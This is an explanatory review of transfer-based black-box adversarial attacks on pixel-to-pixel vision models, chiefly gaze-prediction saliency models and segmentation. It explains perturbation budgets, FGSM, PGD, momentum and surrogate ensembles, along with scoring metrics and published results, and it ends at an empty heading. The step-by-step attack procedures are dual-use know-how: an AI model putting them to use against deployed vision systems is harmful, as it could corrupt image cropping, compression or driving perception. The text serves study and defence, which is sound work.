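# Transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks on saliency prediction and other pixel-to-pixel vision models

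## What are pixel-to-pixel models, and what does it mean to attack one through a surrogate?

A pixel-to-pixel model takes an image and returns a value or label for every pixel, or nearly every pixel. Researchers also call this dense prediction. An image classifier, by contrast, returns one answer for the whole image, such as "dog". Both kinds of model are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the output wrong. The difference between the changed image and the original is called the perturbation, and it can be too faint for a person to notice.

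The most direct way to compute a perturbation requires the parameters of the model under attack, which an attacker often does not have. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then gives the changed image to the model they want to fool, the target. This sometimes works because models that learned the same task from similar data tend to react to similar changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations can fool image classifiers and transfer between them. Classifiers have remained the most popular targets since.

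### The tasks

Saliency prediction means estimating where people will look in an image. To collect the data, researchers show pictures to volunteers, record the points where their gaze rests (fixations) and blur those points into a smooth map. A saliency model has to reproduce this map from the image alone. One standard benchmark, MIT300, has 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds, long enough for about four to six fixations per person (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016, *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*).

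Salient object detection has a similar name but a different goal, which is to find the whole object that stands out and trace its boundary. *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2019) defines such a model as a function from a colour image of width W and height H to a map of the same size with values between 0 and 1, although the training masks contain only zeros and ones.

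In semantic segmentation, the model assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The network usually computes one score per class at each pixel, converts the scores into probabilities and keeps the most probable class (Park, Park and Shin, 2025, *FSPGD*). Cityscapes, a common dataset of street scenes, has 19 classes.

Image translation models convert a picture into another form. *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2019) attacked models trained on paired images: street photographs with label maps, building facades with architectural labels, and satellite images with road maps. Depth estimation models predict each pixel's distance from the camera. Optical flow models predict each pixel's horizontal and vertical movement between two successive video frames.

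A segmentation model labels each pixel correctly or incorrectly, whereas a gaze map or depth map can only be more or less accurate. This difference affects how researchers measure attacks. Studies of classifiers can report a fooling rate, the percentage of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. Most pixel-to-pixel tasks have no such natural line between success and failure, so studies report how much an accuracy score changes.

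### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" has a second meaning in machine learning, which makes the two literatures easy to confuse. In work on explaining classifiers, it means a heat map of the input pixels that most influenced the classifier's output, so it describes the model and doesn't involve human gaze.

Both kinds of map appear in research on adversarial attacks. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) concerns explanation maps and tests them by using them to build transfer attacks on image classifiers. An older method, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, uses an explanation map to choose the few pixels that will most affect a classifier when changed. Neither provides evidence about models that predict gaze. From here on, "saliency" refers to gaze unless otherwise noted.

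Salient object detection is also a poor substitute for gaze prediction. In *AVAtt*, Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2026) recorded people looking at 283 paintings and compared several kinds of map with the recordings using CC, a correlation score (defined below) on which 1 is a perfect match. The best gaze models scored 0.695, and a map built from half of the viewers' recordings scored 0.807 against the other half's. BiRefNet, a salient object detector, scored only 0.204, which is lower than the 0.463 scored by a blob in the middle of every painting. Paintings are an unusual test, and many lack a single obvious object, but the gap is wide enough that an attack result for one task should not be assumed to hold for the other.

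### Who uses gaze maps, and what a wrong one costs

Bylinskii and colleagues list the main applications of saliency models: resizing images around their important content, compression, progressive transmission (sending the important parts first), object and motion detection, and image retrieval. Designers and advertisers use predicted gaze to check a layout before publishing it, and *ViASNet* (2026) extends the idea to video advertisements.

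The best-documented case is automatic cropping. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes a system that cropped photographs in the feed according to where people might look first. Users complained that the crops treated people unequally, and Twitter published its own assessment in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). According to KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*, the tests found that the system favoured White people over Black people and women over men, and the company concluded that people should decide how to crop their pictures. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* examined Twitter's tool alongside similar ones from Google and Apple.

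No attacker was involved in any of this, but the episode gives a fair idea of the harm an attack could do. A wrong gaze map can cut a person out of a preview, blur the wrong part of a compressed image or mislead a designer. These harms are real but modest, and papers on attacks tend to claim more. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (Borji, Che and colleagues, 2019), the first study of attacks on gaze models, warns of danger to security-related applications such as automated driving, and Che and colleagues make a similar point. The support is thin. Both papers cite the same two works for the driving claim, but one is a dataset of where drivers look and the other is about controlling permanent-magnet motors, where "saliency" means a magnetic property of the rotor. The safety argument is stronger for segmentation, which Park and colleagues connect with self-driving vehicles and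 medical imaging.

### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may still be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, and the attacker might know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

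NIST's black-box category covers both query-based and pure transfer attacks. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the target and uses the outputs to improve the perturbation. Akhtar and colleagues divide these attacks by whether the target returns confidence scores or only its final decision. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the adversarial example is finished. The lack of feedback makes this harder, but it also means the target's operator has no stream of odd-looking inputs to notice or block.

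Even a pure transfer attacker knows what task the target performs and has either surrogates for that task or the data to train some. If the surrogates share training images or a feature extractor with the target, the attacker has a further advantage that isn't apparent from the term "black-box".

Authors also use the labels differently. The main attack in Borji and colleagues needs the parameters of the target's early layers but not the later ones. They call it a variant of a "black-box attack with probing", but by NIST's definitions it is a grey-box attack, and Akhtar and colleagues would call it a restricted-knowledge white-box attack. Because it computes gradients on the target's own layers, its success on that model is not evidence of transfer.

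An attack can be untargeted, meaning it only has to make the output wrong, or targeted, meaning it has to produce a particular wrong output. For a targeted attack on a classifier, the attacker chooses a wrong label. For a saliency model, the attacker has to specify an entire map, and usually does so by picking a second picture, called the guide image. The attacker then slightly alters the first picture to try to make the model return the guide's saliency map. For example, a photograph with a dog on the left might yield a map that peaks on the right, where the guide image has a face.

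### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the clean image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the perturbation. Let f be the surrogate, y the correct output and L a loss function, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. An untargeted attack is then the following problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The first constraint limits the size of the perturbation to a budget ε, and the second keeps the result a valid image. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output, here the saliency map of the guide image, and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. Che and colleagues do this with several surrogates at once. They also add the size of the perturbation to the loss as a penalty, so their method favours small changes even within the budget.

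The target model does not appear in the optimisation problem. The attacker wants to maximise the target's loss but cannot compute it, so they maximise the surrogate's loss and hope the target's rises too.

The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. Three are common:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²).
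- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|.

In a four-pixel greyscale image, adding 0.01 to every pixel gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of 0.04, an L2 norm of 0.02 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Adding 0.04 to a single pixel gives a perturbation whose three norms are all 0.04. The two perturbations are therefore the same size under an L1 budget, but only the first fits within an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

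No norm measures what a viewer would notice, and studies differ in which one they use to limit changes to an image. Segmentation studies usually set an L-infinity budget. A common choice in attack research is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Che and colleagues instead use the L1 norm divided by the number of pixels, so a budget of 0.02 limits the average change and allows much larger changes in some places.

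### Computing the perturbation: FGSM, PGD and momentum

Most attacks solve this problem with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each input value, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased a little. These attacks use the gradient to adjust the image while the model's parameters stay fixed, which is the reverse of how training uses gradients.

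In a dense task, the loss has to combine the errors at all output pixels. For segmentation, the standard choice is the average over N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σᵤ ℓᵤ, where ℓᵤ = −log(probability that the model gives to the correct class at pixel u)

The term ℓᵤ is the cross-entropy at one output pixel. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Because L is the average of these terms, its gradient is the average of their gradients. One input pixel typically influences many output pixels, and brightening it might raise the loss at some and lower it at others, so the attack changes it in the direction given by the average gradient. Output pixels that the model already gets wrong still contribute to that average, although raising their loss further doesn't lower the model's accuracy.

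Saliency attacks often use losses computed over the whole map. Che and colleagues combine KL divergence, mean absolute error and negative CC.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient at the clean image. The sign function replaces each nonzero entry with +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. The clip function then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

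The attack uses the sign of the gradient because, for small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at input value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Suppose the gradient on four pixels is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4) and ε is 0.01. The best perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.01. A deep network is not linear, so this prediction holds only near the clean image, which is why one large step is a fairly weak attack.

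**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Despite the name, an untargeted attack climbs the loss. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
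4. Project the result back into the allowed region: reset any value that has moved more than ε from its clean value to the limit, and do the same for values outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, three upward steps of 0.01 take it to 0.53. After a fourth, the projection puts it back at 0.53. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier proposed the same loop without the random start, under the names iterative FGSM and basic iterative method. To make either attack targeted, the attacker uses the loss for the desired output and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

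More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but the attacker cares about the target. A perturbation can become so closely fitted to one model's peculiarities that it does little to any other, much as a model can overfit its training data. **Momentum**, which Dong and colleagues added to the iterative attack, is an early response to this problem. The attacker keeps a running average of past gradients and steps along the sign of that average. Che and colleagues write the average as

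mₜ = μ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and μ, usually 0.9, determines how slowly old gradients fade. Dividing by the L1 norm gives each step's gradient equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose that the normalised gradient at some pixel is +0.4 at the first step and −0.3 at the second. Plain PGD would move the pixel up and then down again. With momentum, the average is 0.04 after the first step and 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 after the second. It is still positive, so the pixel keeps rising. Brief reversals, which are more likely to reflect quirks of the surrogate, have less effect on the result.

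### Scoring the damage

Five scores recur in work on saliency. In each, P is the predicted map and Q is the human map.

CC is Pearson's correlation between the two maps, the covariance of P and Q divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to a map or multiplying the map by a positive number does not change the score. SIM, or similarity, scales each map to sum to 1, takes the smaller of the two values at each pixel and adds these up. KL divergence treats the maps as probability distributions and computes Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Pᵢ), with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A score of zero means a perfect match, and the score becomes very large when the model gives almost no weight to a place where people looked.

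The other two scores use the fixation points themselves. To compute NSS (normalised scanpath saliency), one subtracts the mean of the predicted map, divides by its standard deviation and averages the values at the fixated pixels. An NSS of 1 means that the fixated pixels are, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a fixated location has a higher value in the map than an unfixated one. People tend to look at the middle of any picture, so a map with only a central blob gets a good AUC. Shuffled AUC removes that advantage by drawing the comparison points from fixations on other images, so the central blob scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.

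A four-pixel image shows how an attack affects the scores. Suppose the attacker uses a guide image whose map peaks at pixel 4.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction, clean image | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction, attacked image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Guide | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Every map has a mean of 0.25. Subtracting it leaves (0.35, −0.05, −0.15, −0.15) for the human map and (0.25, 0.05, −0.15, −0.15) for the clean prediction. Multiplying these pixel by pixel and adding gives 0.13. The squared deviations sum to 0.17 for the human map and 0.11 for the prediction, so CC = 0.13 / √(0.17 × 0.11) ≈ 0.95. For the attacked prediction, the deviations are (−0.15, −0.05, −0.05, 0.25), the products sum to −0.08 and the squares to 0.09, so CC = −0.08 / √(0.17 × 0.09) ≈ −0.65. The attack has turned a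 close match into a map that is negatively correlated with where people look. It also lowers SIM from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises KL from 0.03 to 0.84. If the only fixation is at pixel 1, NSS falls from 1.51 to −1.00.

Comparing the predictions with the guide shows how much control the attacker has over the output. CC with the guide rises from −0.66 to 0.97, so the targeted attack has done almost exactly what the attacker wanted. Che and colleagues also run targeted attacks, but they report the loss of agreement with the human map, which measures damage to the prediction rather than control over it.

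Scores on real images also need a baseline. Bylinskii and colleagues give these averages for MIT300:

| Score | Unlimited observers | One observer | Central blob | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| SIM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| NSS | 3.29 | 1.65 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| KL (lower is better) | 0 | 6.19 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

If an attack pushes a model's CC on these photographs below 0.38, the user would do better to ignore the model and assume that everyone looks at the centre. KL scores can mislead, because a map made from one real viewer does worse than chance in the KL row just for being empty in places where other people looked.

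The human map is itself an estimate. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, point out that changing how the fixations are blurred changes every model's CC and KL, whereas a model's NSS and AUC depend only on the raw fixations. They also note that the best saliency models now match or exceed older estimates of human agreement on several benchmarks, which they take as a sign that those estimates were too low. Drops in CC from different attack studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same images and built the human maps in the same way.

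The other tasks have simpler scores. Segmentation studies use mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, the score is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labelling assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If an image contains 100 car pixels and the model finds 80 of them but also labels 20 road pixels as car, the intersection is 80, the union is 120 and the score for cars is 0.67. The mIoU is the average over all classes, so a rare class such as bicycles counts as much as road, and an attack that makes the model miss a few rare classes can lower the score sharply while most pixels are still labelled correctly. A lower mIoU under attack means a stronger attack.

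For image translation, Che and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's output and the reference image, so a stronger attack gives a higher number. On clean Cityscapes images, their target model had an error of 0.0139 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.12 per value. Because translation models' outputs differ from the reference images even without an attack, the increase over the clean error shows the attack's effect.

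## Why would a perturbation made on one model fool another?

A perturbation computed on a surrogate fools the target only if both models react to the same changes in the image. Comparing their gradients gives a first estimate of how much the models need to have in common.

### Gradient alignment

Let gₛ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean image and gₜ the gradient of the target's loss (the subscripts now stand for surrogate and target). An attacker who uses FGSM adds ε · sign(gₛ) to the image. For small ε, the target's loss rises by about

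ε · (gₜ · sign(gₛ))

where the inner product multiplies the two vectors pixel by pixel and adds up the results. An attacker with access to the target would use sign(gₜ) instead and gain ε‖gₜ‖₁, which is the largest first-order rise the budget allows.

For example, a four-pixel image might have surrogate gradient gₛ = (3, −1, 2, −2) and target gradient gₜ = (1, −2, −1, −1). The signs of gₛ are (+1, −1, +1, −1), so moving each pixel by ε in those directions raises the target's loss by ε(1 + 2 − 1 + 1) = 3ε. The largest possible rise is ε(1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 5ε, so the transferred perturbation has 60% of the white-box effect even though it moves the third pixel the wrong way. A wrong sign reduces the effect more at pixels where the target is more sensitive. If only the second pixel's sign had been wrong, the rise would have been just ε.

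Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out this argument for several norms in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* With an L2 budget, the share of the white-box effect that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, a cosine of about 0.45 in the example. The size of gₜ matters separately, because a target with large gradients is easier to attack from any surrogate.

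If the gradients are orthogonal, the first-order effect disappears. With gₜ = (1, −1, −1, 1), the same surrogate gradient has the right sign at two pixels and the wrong sign at the other two, so the target's loss doesn't rise. Real classifiers are close to this case. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04. These are still larger than chance, since two random directions in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. But they imply that a transferred perturbation should have only a few per cent of the white-box effect.

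Attackers can fool other models more often by using larger perturbations. Liu and colleagues measured perturbation size by root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical change per colour value on a 0–255 scale. Perturbations with an RMSD of about 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the model they were made on, but the other models still classified 84–100% of the images correctly. At an RMSD of about 23, the other models' accuracy fell to 5–39%. An RMSD of 23 is a large distortion, since an L-infinity budget of 16/255 caps RMSD at 16. Random noise of the same size left their accuracy at 67–86%, so distortion alone explains only part of the drop.

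Over such distances, the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts how either model behaves, and low cosines between the two models' gradients don't rule out similarities on a larger scale.

### What a map adds

For a pixel-to-pixel model, gₛ is an average of the gradients of thousands of per-pixel losses. Each gradient has a part that the target shares and a part specific to the surrogate. Because one network computes all the output pixels with the same weights, the surrogate-specific parts probably recur across the map and survive the averaging. If they were unrelated from pixel to pixel, most of them would cancel and the attack would transfer better. An attack that takes many steps may also fit the surrogate more closely than an attack on a classifier does, because it has thousands of outputs to fit instead of one.

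This argument is plausible but not established. Demontis et al. and Liu et al. measured gradients only on classifiers, so their results do not show whether the cancelling or the closer fit matters more.

### Where the similarity comes from

**Similar decision boundaries.** A decision boundary separates the inputs that a model assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. Liu and colleagues took one photograph, moved away from it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and plotted where each of the five classifiers began to misclassify it. The boundaries lined up well, although the gradients at the starting point did not. VGG-16 also misclassified images in a small region near the photograph where the other models did not, so a small perturbation that lands there fools only VGG-16.

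Models differ more in which class lies beyond a decision boundary than in where the boundary is. When Liu and colleagues made single-step attacks on VGG-16, images that fooled two models got the same wrong label from both in only 13–43% of cases. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but it helps explain why targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones.

Che and colleagues extend the idea that models have similar decision boundaries to saliency and image translation models, but they assume it without testing it. The idea applies naturally to segmentation, where every pixel has a class. A gaze map has no classes and therefore no decision boundaries, so for saliency models the claim can only mean that different models' maps shift in similar ways.

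Models trained on similar pictures may come to rely on the same visual features, even if they have no training pictures in common. Demontis and colleagues trained surrogate and target models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks transferred almost as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their set. Liu and colleagues sent adversarial images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier with unknown training data and a different set of labels. They judged that 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 received labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received a label close to the intended one.

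The training method also affects which features a model uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks transferred weakly between two classifiers of the same architecture if only one had been trained to resist attacks. Attacks between two resistant classifiers could transfer better, even when their architectures differed. They compare targets of unequal strength by dividing the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. This ratio is a measured counterpart of the 60% in the example above.

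Many pixel-to-pixel models start from a backbone, a feature extractor pretrained to classify images. Two models with the same backbone have nearly identical early layers, so one would expect attacks to transfer easily between them. The evidence from classifiers is indirect and mixed. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found high similarity within families such as VGG and ResNet when they compared only layers at similar depths. When they compared all layers, however, the two most similar networks came from different families. Liu and colleagues found that attacks made on one ResNet did not reliably transfer better to other ResNets than attacks made on VGG-16 did. Those ResNets shared a design but were trained separately, whereas two saliency models may start from the same weights, so the classifier results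 are weak evidence about that case.

Demontis and colleagues trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier. Regularisation penalises complexity during training and produces a smoother function. The strongly regularised versions were better surrogates on average, on both handwritten digits and Android malware. Retraining a complex model on a new sample of the same data can change its loss surface a great deal, so a peak that the attacker finds on that surface may not exist on the target's.

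Later work on classifiers mostly supports this. Klause and Bunzel ran 14 attacks between 20 networks, and AlexNet, a small, old network, was the best surrogate for eight of them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that the surrogates with the strongest preference for simple functions gave the most effective attacks. Size alone is a poor measure of complexity, though. Liu and colleagues got better transfer from the 152-layer ResNet than from the 50-layer one on all three targets they tried with both, and Demontis and colleagues caution against comparing complexity across learning algorithms.

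### Overfitting to the surrogate

In 2018, Dong and colleagues proposed an analogy between making an adversarial example and training a model. The pixels correspond to the parameters, the surrogates to the training images, and the unseen target to the test set. In this analogy, momentum is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogates.

A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, contains a clear example. They made untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and recorded the percentage of images that each model misclassified:

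| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but much less effective on other models. Adding momentum restores the lost transferability. Overfitting to the surrogate may not fully explain this pattern, because the attacks also differ in how much of the perturbation budget they use. The single-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full 16/255. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel changes that much only if every step moves it in the same direction, which momentum makes more likely. The ten-step attack without momentum therefore changes the image less overall.

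### Why several surrogates should help

Fitting the perturbation to several models should reduce overfitting to any one of them, just as more training images help a model generalise. In the four-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient had the wrong sign at the third pixel. A second surrogate with gradient (−1, −2, −3, −1) has the wrong sign only at the first pixel, and alone it also gives a gain of 3ε. The average of the two gradients is (1, −1.5, −0.5, −1.5). Its signs all match the target's, because the correct surrogate has the larger gradient at both the first and third pixels, so the combined attack achieves the full 5ε. If both surrogates had the wrong sign at the same pixel, averaging would not have corrected it, which is why attackers want diverse surrogates.

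Liu and colleagues tested ensembles by attacking four of their five classifiers together and trying the result on the fifth. The ranges below cover all the unseen targets:

| Score on the unseen model | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: images still classified correctly | 5–39% (RMSD about 23) | 0–6% (RMSD about 17) |
| Targeted: images given the chosen label | 0–5% (RMSD about 31) | 11–46% (RMSD about 30) |

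The untargeted ensemble attack did more damage with a smaller perturbation, and the targeted attack went from almost never working to working fairly often. On Clarifai.com, the share of labels close to the intended one rose from 2% to 18%, although the ensemble's perturbations were also larger there. The differences are too big to be luck, even with only 100 test images. But they depend on taking many steps, since targeted attacks that took a single step along the ensemble's gradient transferred no better than before. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because moving in a single direction reaches only a few labels, which seldom include the chosen one.

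Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the training analogy into mathematical form in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They imagine drawing models at random from a distribution. For an adversarial example z, let L_P(z) be the average loss over all the models that could be drawn, and L_E(z) the average over the N surrogates the attacker has. The attacker wants a high L_P but can only compute L_E. The transferability error is

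TE(z) = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

where z* is the best example within the budget. This error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E, so the attack transfers well if the surrogates are representative. Yao and colleagues then bound the gap with a term that, for a simple type of network, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the size of the weights. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves that term. A second term shrinks as the surrogates become less dependent on one another.

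In their experiments, adding surrogates, up to 18 small networks, steadily raised the success rate against a separate ResNet-18. Diversity among the surrogates mattered less than the theory might suggest. The variance among their predictions was at most about a tenth of the loss, so the strength of the attack on the surrogates accounted for most of the result.

An ensemble can also lead the attacker to a flatter part of the loss surface. The loss there stays high despite small differences between surrogate and target that would defeat the attack on a sharp peak. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links transfer to this flatness and to how close the example is to each surrogate's optimum. Its experiments include object detectors as well as classifiers.

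### Predicting the risk of transfer

A company cannot measure its model's exposure by testing every surrogate an attacker might choose. Researchers have recently tried to bound the risk mathematically or predict it from how similar the models are.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2025) bounds an attack's failure on unseen models in terms of its failure on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss around the example, and the discrepancy between the surrogates and the targets. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on an earlier upper bound on transfer, which holds only for small perturbation budgets and depends on how smooth the two models are and on the size and similarity of their gradients.

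*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a lower bound on the success rate of targeted attacks. The bound is 1 − 2κ/γ², where γ is the margin by which the chosen label wins in the ideal case and κ is a limit on how far unseen models depart from that case on average. With κ = 0.02 and γ = 0.4, at least 75% of unseen models give the chosen label. With the same κ and γ = 0.2, the guarantee falls to zero. Calculating such bounds requires knowing how different the unseen models are, which a pure transfer attacker does not know.

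The defender knows one of the two models and can compare it with likely surrogates. Klause and Bunzel did this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks match in which images produce similar internal activations. Pairs of their 20 classifiers scored between 0.32 and 0.57, and the scores did not correlate consistently with any attack's success. A decision tree given the scores and the number of layers predicted success for some attacks with over 90% accuracy. But those attacks succeeded about 92–94% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also have come close.

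CKA similarity is a weak basis for choosing surrogate models, but Cox and Bunzel (2025) use it in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They propose attacking a model with perturbations made on at least one surrogate with high CKA similarity to it (around 0.55 or more) and one with low similarity (around 0.35 or less), then estimating overall risk by regression. They report no experiments. Using both similar and dissimilar surrogates is sensible even if CKA predicts little, because it guards against testing the same weakness repeatedly.

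*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses gradients to choose surrogates for an attack on object detectors. At each step, it compares each candidate's gradients with those of the detectors already chosen, finds the highest cosine similarity, and adds the candidate for which this value is lowest. Gradient similarity is a more direct measure of what the attack exploits, and the attacker can compute it without seeing the target.

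A surrogate's robustness seems to be a poor predictor of how well its perturbations transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking and used each to attack the others. Across nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

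All these methods concern averages over many images. Predicting a single case is even harder. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. This may not matter to an attacker who can tolerate many failures, but one who gets a single attempt cannot rely on a high average success rate.

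## How fragile are saliency models, and do attacks on a single model carry over?

An attacker with access to a saliency model's layers can ruin its predictions with perturbations too faint to see. In the first tests, in 2019, the same perturbations had little effect on other saliency models. Later tests on segmentation models found much stronger transfer in some cases, especially when the perturbations were larger or the surrogate and target had the same backbone.

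### An attack on hidden features

The attacks described so far measure the loss at the model's output, but Borji and colleagues measured it at a hidden layer. Each hidden layer of a convolutional network contains a stack of channels, each a small map of how strongly some feature is present in different parts of the image. The feature might be an edge in early layers or part of a face in deeper ones. If an altered photograph produces almost the same channels as a guide image, the later layers will produce almost the same saliency map for both.

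The targeted attack works as follows:

1. Pick a hidden layer and about 32 of its channels.
2. Run the guide image through the network as far as that layer and record the activations in those channels.
3. Do the same with the image under attack, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of activations.
4. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it.
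5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The loss doesn't depend on anything after the chosen layer, which is why the attack needs only the model's early layers.

Attacks on deeper layers succeeded more often, probably because fewer layers remained to dampen the change before it reached the output. Attacks on layers with larger receptive fields (the area of the image that can influence a unit) produced sparser perturbations, which alter fewer pixels. Even on the same network, attacks on different layers produced visibly different perturbations.

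Borji and colleagues attacked 12 versions of gaze models, including SALICON, an early deep saliency model built on the VGG-16 image classifier. On clean images, SALICON's predictions had a correlation coefficient (CC) of 0.748 with human gaze. The targeted attack reduced this to 0.279. An untargeted attack reduced it to −0.262, which means the model tended to predict attention where people did not look.

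The targeted attack may have succeeded despite its higher score. Gaze maps share a bias towards the centre, so even if the model returned the guide's map perfectly, its output would still partly match the human map for the original photograph.

### Transfer between gaze models

Borji and colleagues also applied perturbations made using one saliency model to other models, whose predictions barely changed, even when the two models were single-stream and multi-stream versions of the same design. A multi-stream model passes the image, often at different sizes, through parallel branches and combines the results.

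They then shuffled the rows or columns of a perturbation, which destroyed its effect on the model it was made for. Shuffling keeps every value in the perturbation, so all the norms stay the same. The attack therefore depends on how the changes are arranged, relative to one another and to the underlying image, and not just on the amount of noise added.

This sensitivity may help explain the weak transfer. A second model has different filters, which may respond to a finely tuned pattern much as they would to a shuffled one. In a multi-stream target, resizing the image could also blur the pattern before it reaches some branches. Borji and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

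Their experiment is also a hard test for the attacker. The perturbations were sparse and faint, and the attack fitted them to a few dozen channels in one layer of one network. The result is good evidence that this attack transfers poorly between the gaze models of the time, but weaker evidence about attacks that use more of the perturbation budget or that use momentum or other measures against overfitting.

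### Using surrogates to guide queries

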